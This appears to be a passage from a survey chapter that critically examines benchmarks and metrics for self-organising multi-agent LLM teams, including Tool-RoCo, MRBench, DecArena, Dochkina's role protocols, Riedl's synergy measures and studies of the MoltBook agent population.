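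The original measure from Davtyan and colleagues shows which network is best at which pictures. It treats the network with the lowest error on a picture as that picture's "agent", whether or not the system sent the picture to that network. The borrowed version instead measures which agent did which job, so identical agents can score 1 just because their prompts told them to keep to separate jobs, even if the separation doesn't improve the quality of their work.

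## Tool-RoCo: scoring how agents call in and release teammates

Specialisation and utilisation describe how active agents divide a job. A team that organises itself also has to decide which agents should be active. Each one uses tokens and can get in the others' way, so a good team calls in a teammate only when it needs one and releases it when it doesn't. Tool-RoCo tries to score these decisions. Zhang and colleagues give simulated robots one tool for activating a teammate and another for releasing it, and count how often the robots use each. They conclude that language models rarely ask for help and seldom release a teammate once it is active. Recording these decisions as tool calls is a good idea, but the two scores based on the calls can't show whether a team had too many members or too few.

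### The tasks and the tools

All three tasks involve robot arms around a table:

- In CABINET, three robots called Alice, Bob and Chad must put a mug and a cup on the correct coasters. The mug is on the table and the cup is inside a cabinet.
- In PACK, Alice and Bob stand on opposite sides of the table and pack groceries into a bin.
- In SORT, three robots move three cubes to their target panels in a row of seven. Each robot can reach only some of the panels, so the robots have to pass cubes along.

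The number of robots a task needs depends on what each robot can reach, which *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) set for the original versions of the tasks. In CABINET, Alice and Bob must hold the two doors open while Chad reaches inside, so the task needs all three robots. Once the cup is out, Chad can finish alone. In PACK, either robot can handle every item, so one could do the whole task given enough time.

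Each robot in Tool-RoCo has eight or nine tools. Most, such as PICK, PLACE and OPEN, act on objects. The two cooperative tools connect a robot to the active-agent pool, which lists the robots currently taking part, or disconnect it. Robots choose these tools in the same way as ordinary ones, so Zhang and colleagues call the approach "agent-as-tool". The cooperative calls only change which robots are active, whereas the orchestrator in AOrchestra also passes on an instruction and gets a result back when it delegates.

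Zhang and colleagues compare four set-ups:

| Set-up | Who decides | What the decision-maker sees | Robots active at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised cooperation | One model for all the robots | The whole state | All |
| Centralised self-organisation | One model for all the robots | The whole state | None, until the model activates them |
| Decentralised cooperation | A separate model for each robot | That robot's local view | All |
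| Self-organisation | A separate model for each robot | That robot's local view | One, chosen at random |

Tool-RoCo ranks the set-ups in this order, from easiest to hardest. Only the two self-organising set-ups include the cooperative tools, so only they receive cooperation scores.

### An episode that starts with one robot

The following SORT episode is invented, but its starting position and reach limits come from RoCo. The panels run from 1 on the left to 7 on the right. Alice can reach panels 1 to 3, Bob 3 to 5 and Chad 5 to 7. The pink cube starts on panel 1 and must go to 4, the yellow cube starts on 3 and must go to 6, and the blue cube starts on 5 and must go to 2.

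Suppose each panel holds one cube, each active robot makes one call per turn, and moving a cube takes one call. A newly activated robot can act from the next turn. Only Chad is active at the start.

| Turn | Alice | Bob | Chad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inactive | Inactive | Connects Bob |
| 2 | Inactive | Moves yellow from 3 to 4 | Waits |
| 3 | Inactive | Moves blue from 5 to 3 | Connects Alice |
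| 4 | Moves blue from 3 to 2 | Moves yellow from 4 to 5 | Waits |
| 5 | Moves pink from 1 to 3 | Waits | Moves yellow from 5 to 6 |
| 6 | Waits | Moves pink from 3 to 4 | Waits |

Chad can't do anything useful with the cubes at first. Chad can reach only the blue cube, which has to move left, away from Chad's panels. Chad therefore has to work out which teammate to call. Bob is the right choice because every cube has to pass through Bob's part of the row.

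In turn 5, Bob could also release Alice and Chad instead of waiting, because they are making their last moves. Disconnecting them would leave Bob as the only active robot in turn 6 and avoid two pointless calls.

### Two scores for cooperation

The cooperative tool ratio, CT, is the share of all tool calls that activate or release a teammate. The self-organisation ratio, SO, is the share of those cooperative calls that are activations:

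$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac{N_{\text{cooperative}}}{N_{\text{tools}}}\qquad\mathrm{SO}=\frac{N_{\text{activate}}}{N_{\text{cooperative}}+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The episode in the table has 14 calls, counting waits, and two of them are activations, so CT is 2/14 = 14.3% and SO is 100%. If Bob releases the others in turn 5, the episode has 12 calls and three are cooperative, so CT rises to 25% and SO falls to 67%.

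The second version is slightly better but has a lower SO. Zhang and colleagues introduce SO as a measure of how actively agents seek help, which suggests that higher is better, but they interpret the high values they find as a failure to release teammates.

The benchmark also measures basic tool use. Tool calling is the share of calls that name a real tool, and parameter validation is the share with correctly formatted arguments. Execution validity is the share that work in the simulator without breaking a rule or getting in another robot's way. The reflection rate is how often the feedback changes from one call to the next, and the modification rate is how often it improves. A team wins if it finishes the task in time.

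The reflection rate is a poor measure of reflection because it rises when the feedback gets worse and gives lower scores to models that get things right the first time. In centralised SORT, GPT-4.1 had a reflection rate of 63.64% and GPT-5 had 24.69%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 reflects better, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-5 had fewer mistakes to correct, since 85.54% of its calls worked, compared with 58.18% of GPT-4.1's.

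### What the models did

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, with five episodes per task. Each episode allowed ten turns and up to five attempts to replan. That is short for a benchmark of long-term cooperation; AgentWorld, covered later, uses longer tasks. The experiments cost about $110, or 46 cents per episode if every model played five episodes of every task in every set-up. All four models were well behind the best available by December 2026.

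The table shows how many of the three tasks each model won:

| Set-up | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised cooperation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Centralised self-organisation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Decentralised cooperation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-organisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each combination of model, task and set-up gets a single tick or cross for its five episodes. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how many successes earn a tick. A model that succeeds in 20% of episodes would get a tick 67% of the time if one success is enough, but only 6% of the time if it needs three.

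The next table gives, as rounded percentages, the cooperation scores that Zhang and colleagues report, with CT before the slash and SO after it.

| Set-up and task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised self-organisation: | | | | |
| CABINET | 1.7 / 91 | 2.4 / 93 | 8.2 / 74 | 9.3 / 73 |
| PACK | 0 / 0 | 1.8 / 100 | 5.7 / 84 | 2.1 / 50 |
| SORT | 0.5 / 100 | 1.7 / 100 | 4.5 / 100 | 2.1 / 85 |
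| Self-organisation: | | | | |
| CABINET | 0 / 0 | 4.2 / 100 | 17.2 / 100 | 26.3 / 100 |
| PACK | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 100 | 5.7 / 100 |
| SORT | 1.8 / 100 | 1.7 / 100 | 2.8 / 100 | 10.8 / 100 |

The clearest result, in the lower half, is that robots with their own models never released one another. SO was 100% whenever they made any cooperative calls. But models can release teammates, because when one model controlled all the robots in CABINET, releases made up about a quarter of the cooperative calls by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. A central model sees the whole state, so it can tell when a robot has finished, but a robot with only a local view may not be able to. Robots also have little reason to release anyone in a ten-turn episode, as the SORT example shows.

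### What would an ideal team score?

Suppose one robot in a team of three activates each of its partners once, and the team makes 36 other calls. The team's CT is 2/38 = 5.3% and its SO is 100%. If the job needs all three robots throughout, the team has organised itself perfectly. Yet its scores are close to the averages Zhang and colleagues report, 7.09% for CT and 96.42% for SO, and they take those averages as evidence that agents seldom call for help and can't release teammates.

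Interpreting either score requires knowing which robots the task needed. CT also depends on how many calls the team makes in total. The robots in the SORT example made the same two activations but scored 14.3%, because they finished with only 12 other calls. A team that makes dozens of failed calls will have a low CT even if it calls in exactly the right teammates. This may explain part of the gap between the small and large models, since most of the small models' calls failed.

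A high CT isn't good evidence of cooperation either. An agent that picked at random from nine tools, two of them cooperative, would have a CT of about 22%, and only GPT-5 in self-organised CABINET scored higher. The random agent would also pick activations and releases equally often, so its SO would be about 50%.

When only one robot starts active, SO effectively ranges from about 50% to 100%, and a value of 96% has to be read on that scale. A team can't release teammates it hasn't called in, so even a team that releases every robot it calls in scores 50%.

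If a team makes no cooperative calls, SO is undefined, but the formula gives 0. This happened in four of the 24 combinations. The zeros look like the worst possible score for seeking help, but making no cooperative calls can be sensible in PACK, where one robot can handle every item. However, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRBench* that all four combinations failed, and that Tool-RoCo doesn't score whether leaving a robot out was right.

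An agent can get a perfect self-organisation (SO) score without making a single successful call. In self-organised SORT, GPT-4o mini scored 100% on SO, but none of its calls had valid parameters and none worked. Apparently, the robot tried to activate a teammate and failed, but the attempt still counted towards SO.

### Checking the averages

The headline averages don't obviously follow from the published scores. The plain average over all 24 combinations is 4.6% for CT and 77.0% for SO. Leaving out the four combinations with no cooperative calls raises these to 5.6% and 92.5%. Using only the self-organisation set-up doesn't reproduce the headline figures either.

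Zhang and colleagues may have added up all the calls before dividing, which would give more weight to combinations with many calls. They don't say how they averaged or publish the counts, so readers can't check this from the paper. The choice of average changes SO by almost 20 percentage points, mainly because different averages treat the four zeros differently.

The tool-use results also contain at least two impossible entries, both for GPT-4o mini. In decentralised SORT, 9.52% of its calls named a real tool but 10.19% worked. In self-organised PACK, according to the reflection rate, the feedback never changed, but according to the modification rate, it improved after 2.68% of calls. These errors don't affect GPT-5's results, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences elsewhere in the data.

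### Is self-organisation really the hardest set-up?

Wins across the four set-ups go from 10 to 7 to 0 and then up to 2, whereas they should fall at each step if each set-up were harder than the last. Both wins in the last set-up came from GPT-5, which won CABINET and PACK when the robots had to organise themselves but won nothing when all of them started active.

With one tick for five episodes, chance could explain this, but PACK may also have been easier under self-organisation, the supposedly harder set-up. The share of GPT-5's calls that worked rose from 36.91% in decentralised cooperation to 83.67% in self-organisation, and GPT-4.1's rose from 13.33% to 40.37%. The groceries stand close together, so two robots moving at once can easily collide. Self-organisation starts with one robot, which prevents these collisions for as long as that robot works alone.

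This explanation doesn't cover every task. In SORT, a smaller share of GPT-5's calls worked in self-organisation than in decentralised cooperation, which makes sense because a lone robot in that task is often stuck. In CABINET, the share rose only from 21.17% to 30.00%.

The step from centralised cooperation to centralised self-organisation has a similar problem. GPT-5 won all three tasks in both set-ups, and a larger share of its calls worked under self-organisation, rising from 51.61% to 72.09% in PACK. Choosing which robots to activate adds a decision, but it also reduces the number of robots the model has to control at once.

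Running PACK with one robot permanently active and no cooperative tools would be a useful check. If GPT-5 did just as well, its success in the self-organising version would be evidence that one robot is easier to manage than two, not that the robots organised themselves well. But a single robot might reach the time limit before finishing, since successful runs took an average of 9.9 steps when Mandi and colleagues had two GPT-4 robots discuss their plans in PACK.

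### Scoring against the team a task needs

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CT and SO don't capture everything about collaboration, and that two simple cooperative tools can't represent every way of organising a team. They recommend that future work measure how efficiently agents cooperate over time and how many activations are redundant. They also plan to turn Tool-RoCo into a training environment. If that training rewarded a high CT, agents could learn to call and release teammates for no reason, a problem similar to the spurious parallelism that Moonshot had to discourage. Zhang and colleagues posted the paper in November 2025 and last revised it three days later. No replication seems to have appeared since.

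Measuring redundant activations requires knowing which robots a task needs. *VIKI-R* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced VIKI-Bench, which does this in a simple way. A model receives a picture of several robots and an instruction, then chooses which robots to activate. It scores 1 if its choice exactly matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. This penalises missing and unnecessary robots, but it can also penalise a different team that would have done the job equally well.

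MRBench goes further by calculating the answer. Chen and colleagues describe each task as a set of jobs, and work out which robot arms can reach the places where each job happens. A team is feasible if it can cover every job and has a separate arm, or a suitable object, for each job that must happen at the same time. The right answer is the smallest feasible team:

$$\mathrm{MSS}(A,P)=\underset{T\subseteq A,\;T\text{ feasible}}{\arg\min}\;|T|$$

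Here $A$ is the set of available arms, $P$ is the set of objects that could replace an arm, such as a weight that holds a door open, and $T$ is a candidate team. If several teams tie for smallest, any of them counts as correct.

There are eight tasks, each with five versions that have the same goal but different equipment:

| Version | What changes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing; three arms are available | All three arms |
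| Surplus | A fourth arm is available | A smallest team, with at least one arm left out |
| Shortfall | A necessary arm is missing | The task is impossible |
| Swapped | A different kind of arm replaces one of the three | Impossible in six tasks, two arms in the other two |
| Borrow | An arm is missing, but an object can do its job | Two arms and the right object |

Comparing versions of a task exposes rules of thumb that would score well on a single version. One such rule, which mostly counts the arms and never measures what they can reach, gets 81.5% of individual scenes right but gets all five versions right for only 26.0% of tasks.

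Chen and colleagues tested four ways of choosing the team with Claude Sonnet 5.5, including one in which each arm had its own model and the models discussed which arms should take part. These methods chose the right team 76% to 82% of the time, but got all five versions right only 19% to 32% of the time. Their own method, MRScissors, scored 91.2% and 59.4% on the same two measures. It has a model list the jobs without seeing which arms are available. Ordinary software then measures what each arm can do and searches for the smallest team.

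Across the four other methods and two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, 270 wrong answers named too few arms and 76 named too many, which doesn't fit the idea that models usually bring in too many teammates. These counts are better evidence about recruitment than Tool-RoCo's scores because each answer has a known correct team. They don't measure whether models release teammates at the right time, since the methods choose the team before the robots start moving.

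A benchmark could measure releases by repeating the same search at every turn. Let $A_t$ be the robots active in turn $t$, and $M_t$ the smallest team that can finish the task from the state at the start of that turn. The share of robot-turns that the team wasted on unnecessary members is then

$$\text{Redundancy}=\frac{\sum_t |A_t\setminus M_t|}{\sum_t |A_t|}$$

where $A_t\setminus M_t$ contains the active robots that the rest of the job doesn't need. If there are several smallest teams, the benchmark should use the one closest to the active team.

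In the SORT example, the job needs all three robots until the end of turn 5. Only Bob's last move remains after that, so Alice and Chad are redundant in turn 6. The team was active for 14 robot-turns, which gives a redundancy of 2/14 = 14%. If Bob releases the other two in turn 5, redundancy falls to zero. Which episode is better is clear from this score, but not from SO.

A robot that never called anyone could also have zero redundancy, so the benchmark should report redundancy alongside task success and the number of turns. In SORT, for example, Chad would make no progress alone. If Chad called Bob several turns late, redundancy might stay low, but the team would take longer than necessary.

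The smallest team isn't always the best either. In PACK, a second robot may be unnecessary but still save several turns. Judging whether calling it in was a mistake therefore requires a benchmark that sets a deadline or penalises both time and active robots.

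## Self-organisation among agents with no coordinator

MRBench gives a model a list of every available robot arm. A large decentralised network has no such list, so an agent that needs help may not know which others could provide it. The agents have to work out among themselves who asks whom for help, who does what and who does not take part.

Patterns that look like organisation can also arise by coincidence. Ten copies of one model will often react alike to the same message without coordinating, and agents with different prompts will behave differently without having agreed to divide the work. A good test therefore needs either a task that agents can't complete unless they organise, or a comparison with agents that had no chance to organise. DecArena, which Cheng and colleagues released in November 2026, uses a task of the first kind.

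### Finding a tool through neighbours

In DecArena, an agent sees only its own tools, its direct neighbours and the messages it receives. One agent, the entry agent, gets a task that names the tools to use. Suppose the task is to run `transform_cs_ml_00123` on the text Z4P3, and the entry agent, A, doesn't own this tool and has three neighbours, B, C and D. The tool belongs to E, which is a neighbour of C but not of A. A can ask C, C can pass the request to E, and E can run the tool and send the result back through C.

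An agent that receives a request can reject it, return a result or forward the request to one or more neighbours. The 60 simplest tasks involve applying one to three tools to the original text. Another 40 add a tool that merges the results, and the 40 hardest also involve transforming the merged text. That makes 140 tasks, although the total in the paper's introduction is 160.

Each network contains 372 tools drawn from a synthetic bank of more than 100,000, and the tasks need half of those 372. Each tool scrambles its input with a secret key that only its owner holds, so an agent can't guess the output from the tool's name. A correct answer is therefore strong evidence that the requests reached the right owners.

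DecArena doesn't test whether agents can work out what help they need, because the task names the exact tools. They still have to find out who can help.

### What the three scores reward

Success is the share of runs in which the final answer is exactly right. The collaboration score gives partial credit for three steps:

$$\text{Collaboration}=\frac{|R\cap Q|+|R\cap\Gamma|+|R\cap C|}{3|R|}$$

Here $R$ is the set of tools the task needs from other agents, $Q$ the tools that someone requested, $\Gamma$ the tools that returned a result, and $C$ the tools whose output the team got right. If the entry agent already owns every tool, the score is 100% by convention.

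Efficiency is also an average of three parts:

$$\text{Efficiency}=\frac13\left(\frac{V}{\max(V,n)}+\frac{1}{\bar f}+\min\left(1,\frac{r^*}{r}\right)\right)$$

The run makes $n$ visits to agents, takes $r$ rounds and forwards each request to an average of $\bar f$ neighbours. $V$ is one more than the distance to the farthest owner, and $r^*$ is the number of rounds an ideal search would take. In the example, E is two links away, so $V$ is 3 and $r^*$ is 5. Three possible runs would score as follows:

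| Run | Success | Collaboration | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents forward the request to three neighbours each and find E, using 12 visits and five rounds | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| A asks B, which rejects the request, and A submits a guess | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| A submits a guess without asking anyone | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An agent that gives up at once gets a perfect efficiency score. In practice, one routing method on the model Muse Glimmer 30B scored 99.3% on efficiency but 2.5% on collaboration and 1.7% on success. Cheng and colleagues recognise that failed runs can look efficient and define a separate efficiency score for successful runs, but their results tables give only one efficiency figure.

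### Flooding the network or choosing a route

Cheng and colleagues compared several ways of passing requests on. In Reflex, the basic version, the model decides using only what its agent can currently see. In Broadcast, software overrides the model and forwards every request to all neighbours. In one oracle version, the entry agent learns who owns each tool and a shortest route to it, and in the other, every agent does.

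GraphHarness is the paper's own method. Before the test, neighbouring agents exchange notes about their tools and routes while working on practice tasks, so information spreads beyond direct neighbours. During the test, each agent also remembers which neighbours led to results. The table shows success rates.

| Model | Reflex | Broadcast | Oracle, entry agent | Oracle, all agents | GraphHarness |
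|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 5.0% | 56.2% | 33.3% | 13.1% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.4% | 71.3% | 33.5% | 27.7% | 30.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2.5% | 72.8% | 33.6% | 5.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1.5% | 15.7% | – | – | 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3.3% | 20.6% | – | – | 45.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.2% | 40.6% | – | – | 53.7% |

GraphHarness's headline gain of 48.5 points is its lead over Reflex with Qwen3.8. Against Broadcast, GraphHarness wins with the three Qwen models and loses with the other three, by 28 to 41 points. It is more efficient than Broadcast with all six models, but the efficiency score covers only the test runs and leaves out the practice stage.

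Broadcast's success shows that most of these models can finish many of the tasks when something else handles the forwarding. This success isn't evidence of self-organisation, because the agents don't choose whom to ask.

With the oracle, an agent that knew the route still succeeded only about a third of the time, so finding the owner can't be the only difficulty. Giving the route to every agent lowered performance for all three models tested. The agents may also be failing to relay requests and results, or the extra information may confuse them. Each route starts from the entry agent, so an agent halfway along has to find its own place on it.

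When both used the same model, GraphHarness beat the entry-agent oracle by 5 points on Muse Glimmer and trailed it by 5 and 3 points on the two Gemma models. The paper's summary table shows GraphHarness 20 points ahead, at 53.7% to 33.6%, but in the full results the 33.6% is listed under Muse Glimmer rather than Qwen3.8.

The distance between agents and the network's topology should matter a great deal. Cheng and colleagues built networks of 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents, each in three forms. In the random form, links don't depend on which tools agents own. In the semantic form, agents with related tools tend to be neighbours. The scale-free form has a few highly connected hubs, which also tend to own more tools. With 1,000 agents, the average distance between two agents is 4.06 links in the random network and 3.43 in the scale-free one.

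The paper reports no scores by distance or by topology, although it defines categories for both. This makes the overall success rates hard to interpret. In the random network of ten agents, 69% of pairs are direct neighbours, compared with only 0.6% in the random network of 1,000 agents. A 50% success rate, unremarkable in the smaller network, would be impressive in the larger one.

The experiment with unreliable agents is more informative. When one agent always forwarded requests to the least promising neighbour, GraphHarness's success fell from 53.7% to 22.5%, and with three such agents it fell to 3.2%. A few bad intermediaries can therefore make a network fail at most tasks, even when it has no coordinator to act as a single point of failure.

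Cheng and colleagues conclude that even the best models need explicit mechanisms like GraphHarness. Their experiments can't support this, because they tested no model larger than 35 billion parameters and none of the strongest models available in November 2026.

### Letting agents choose their own roles

DecArena's agents look for help but don't decide how to divide a job. Dochkina (2026) studied that decision in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, using more than 25,000 task runs. The runs covered eight models, teams of 4 to 256 agents and eight protocols (rules for who decides what and when), four of which the paper reports in detail. Quality scores range from 0.25 to 1.

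| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1 mini | Later test: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order, see all earlier work and choose for themselves | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce their intentions, then all decide at once | 0.510 | – |
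| Shared | Agents see the roles from previous tasks and all decide at once | 0.503 | – |

The two headline figures come from different tests. Sequential beat Coordinator by 14% in the later test, and it beat Shared, which Dochkina calls fully autonomous, by 44% in the pilot. Sequential also beat Coordinator by about 12% with each of the open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.

Agents do better with a little imposed structure and free choice of role than with either full control or full freedom, a result Dochkina calls the "endogeneity paradox". But the protocols also differ in what the agents can see. A Sequential agent reads everything its predecessors have finished, so it can fill gaps and correct mistakes. Coordinator's agents can't do this because they work in parallel. Shared's agents duplicate one another's roles because they can't see what anyone else is doing on the current task,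 not because they have too much freedom.

Dochkina's explanation for the result is that completed work is the most useful information an agent can have. If so, agents with assigned roles might do as well when they work in the same order and can read the same earlier outputs. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that choosing roles helped.

Dochkina concludes that models need a certain level of ability before self-organisation helps, and that rigid structure suits those below it, but the evidence for this threshold is thin and comes mainly from one model, GLM-5. With eight agents, free choice of role raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's quality from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. In another experiment, however, GLM-5 did better under Sequential, where agents choose their own roles, than under Coordinator.

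### How Dochkina measured quality and counted roles

GPT-4o judged all the work in the early experiments, and GPT-5.4 judged all of it in the later ones. The judge rated accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use from 1 to 4, and the quality score is the sum divided by 16. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.25, which makes percentage gains awkward to interpret. On the judge's scale, the 14% gain is a rise in the average rating from 3.07 to 3.50, and the 44% gain is a rise from 2.01 to 2.90.

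The tasks are synthetic business problems, such as planning a security migration, and many have no single right answer. Dochkina acknowledges that the judge may therefore reward longer or more polished work. This could raise the scores of sequential teams, since later agents can build on earlier text.

No agent attempted the same tasks alone, so the results can't show that any of these teams was worthwhile. The team-size experiments suggest that many of the agents weren't needed. On the easiest tasks, average quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, and about 45% of the agents in the largest teams did nothing. Dochkina presents the stable quality as successful scaling, but we'd also expect scores to stay flat near the ceiling if the extra agents contributed nothing.

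Eight agents invented 5,006 unique roles, and 64 agents invented 5,010. Each new name that an agent gave itself counted as a role. "Security reviewer" and "security auditor" would be two roles even if the agents did identical work, and a name that mentions the task will be new whenever the task is new. A better test would apply the specialisation measure from the section on roles, or swap two agents' role names and check whether their work changed.

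The agents' decisions to stay out of a task are better evidence of self-organisation because they change who does the work. In one experiment, 38 of the 60 Sequential agents that contributed nothing had withdrawn by choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 0.8%. Dochkina links withdrawal to higher quality by comparing Sequential with Coordinator, but the two differ in many other ways, so we still don't know whether these were good decisions. Forcing some of the withdrawn agents to take part and checking whether the result improved would test this directly.

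### Coordinating without messages

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asks how to tell from a group's behaviour whether the group is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or know how many others there are.

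Agents can fail at the game because they all follow the same sensible strategy. Suppose two agents' guesses must add up to 25, and both agents search by halving the remaining range. They eventually narrow it to 12 and 13. If both guess 12, the total is 24, and if both guess 13, it is 26. They then succeed only if one guesses 12 and the other 13, even though both have received the same feedback.

A single agent choosing the total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. Riedl does not claim that a group does better than one agent here. The difficulty comes entirely from dividing the total among the agents, so the game tests coordination in isolation but is a poor model of useful work.

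### Redundancy and synergy

Riedl's test uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing helps us predict another. Suppose two agents each guess high or low with equal probability, and we use their guesses to predict whether the group's next result will be high or low. With one bit of mutual information, we can predict the result perfectly, and with zero bits, the guesses don't help.

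| Case | From agent 1's guess | From agent 2's guess | From both guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents always guess alike, and the next result matches their guess | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The agents guess independently, and the next result is high only if their guesses differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

When the agents guess alike, their information is redundant, because either guess tells us everything. When the result depends on whether they differ, the information is synergistic, because it exists only in the combination. In general, the information that two agents give about a target splits into four parts:

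$$I(X_i,X_j;T)=\mathrm{Unique}_i+\mathrm{Unique}_j+\mathrm{Redundancy}+\mathrm{Synergy}$$

Riedl applies this to every pair of agents, taking $T$ to be the pair's guesses in the next round. A separate test looks at the whole group:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target. A positive $S$ means the group's error predicts the next error better than the individual guesses' contributions added together. In the two cases in the table, if the current result always predicts the next one, $S$ is 1 − (1+1) = −1 for the agents that guess alike and 1 − 0 = 1 for the independent ones. Redundancy therefore lowers $S$ and can hide real synergy.

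Shared feedback alone makes agents change their guesses together, so a high score may be a coincidence. To check, Riedl recalculates the scores on scrambled records. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes any lasting individual roles, and shuffling or shifting the rounds disrupts the timing between agents. If the scrambled records score as high as the real ones, the score isn't evidence of organisation. Riedl also compares the groups with simple programs that all follow the halving strategy and can't coordinate.

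### What the prompts changed

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- The Plain prompt gives the rules and recommends halving the range.
- The Persona prompt also gives each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- The ToM prompt (for "theory of mind") keeps the personas and also tells agents to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust to complement them.

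Agents differed from one another more consistently with Persona than with Plain, and most consistently with ToM. ToM was also the only condition in which the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than scrambled records did. Riedl interprets this as a change from a loose collection of agents to an integrated group.

Much of this organisation came from the prompts. The personas gave the agents different starting points, and the ToM prompt included an instruction to look for complementary roles. The agents still had to work out who would go high and who would go low, but the idea of dividing up this way came from the designer.

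The synergy results also depend heavily on the method. The pairwise test found significant synergy in 37% of Plain groups, 44% of Persona groups and 18% of ToM groups. Plain and Persona passed and ToM failed when Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed steady trends over time, but only ToM passed in the comparison with the halving programs. On the whole-group test, about 3.5% of groups were individually significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although a test that pooled all the groups was highly significant. Riedl reasonably considers the comparison with the halving programs stricter, but a benchmark isn't ready to compare models if its ranking reverses with such choices.

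Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination did (p = 0.014). This fits the game, where agents need to pursue the same target while making different moves. But it is only a correlation, and the estimated gain in success from the theory-of-mind prompt increasing synergy narrowly missed significance.

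*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests like Riedl's before they call a team more than the sum of its parts. I think this is the right check on such claims, but it can't replace a measure of success, because a team can pass the test and still do its job badly.

### A population with no set task

MoltBook is a Reddit-like discussion site where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed 90,704 active agents over about three weeks from January 2026. Nobody had assigned the agents a joint task, so the framework scores three observable features: the positions agents occupy in the network, how phrases spread, and how well groups handle technical discussions.

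To identify roles, Yee and Koh grouped agents by their pattern of interactions. The groups scored 0.91 out of a maximum of 1 for separation, but 93.5% of agents fell into one group that hardly took part. As they acknowledge, the high score mostly reflects the gap between active and inactive agents. They also classified 91% of agents as "generalists", a label for agents with no extreme behaviour, so an agent that rarely does anything can get it without having a role.

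The framework measures the spread of information by counting a cascade whenever at least two agents use the same phrase of two to five words. Agents running on the same model are likely to share many phrases without having read each other's posts. A fair baseline would count how often a phrase appears in the posts of agents that couldn't have seen it. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many of the 10,323 cascades involved one agent influencing another.

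The third part comes closest to measuring cooperation. Out of 60,045 technical discussions, 164 had at least three agents, five comments, a technical keyword and a duration of 30 minutes. Each received a quality score:

$$Q=0.3\,(\text{code})+0.3\,(\text{comments})+0.2\,(\text{tests})+0.2\,(\text{valid syntax})$$

Yee and Koh count a discussion as successful if $Q$ is at least 0.5, and 11 of the 164 discussions (6.7%) met this threshold. Group discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than threads by single agents, which Yee and Koh describe as the cost of coordination.

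But a discussion without code can score at most 0.3, so a group that solved a design problem perfectly in words would fail. The syntax check also accepts only Python. Single-agent threads may contain more code because agents use them to present finished work, while groups may discuss harder or vaguer questions. Yee and Koh matched the threads by length and community, but they warn that the group discussions may still be harder. The result fairly describes how much code each type of thread contains, but it is weak evidence about whether cooperation helped.

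Another difficulty in scoring such a population is that people run the agents, so evaluators first have to establish which behaviour is the agents' own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used timing to separate autonomous activity from posts that humans had prompted, since autonomous agents post at regular intervals. It found that the stories that made MoltBook famous, in which agents founded religions and declared hostility to humanity, were overwhelmingly human-driven. *Agents in the Wild*, by contrast, describes governance, economies and organised religion as developing spontaneously within three to five days, though it also finds the interaction "structurally hollow".

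Heavy activity isn't evidence of organisation either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on the site were very active but barely responded to feedback or to one another, and that no lasting leaders emerged.

One way to score a population that has no task is to set it problems with known answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, placed their own agents on MoltBook, disguised as ordinary members, to post such problems. These included expert exam questions, questions that required combining facts scattered across several comments, and requests to continue a count. The population did worse than individual leading models on the hard questions, and most posts, including the counting ones, received no reply. Agents that did reply often combined the scattered facts correctly.

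This is a much better test than counting phrases, because the researchers know what a good response would be. However, the agents may have stayed silent because they are unable to organise, or because they had no reason to answer a stranger's question. Li and colleagues conclude that a large population doesn't produce collective intelligence by itself, which fits either explanation. Offering a reward for correct answers would help to tell the two apart.

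### Should self-organisation count as a goal?

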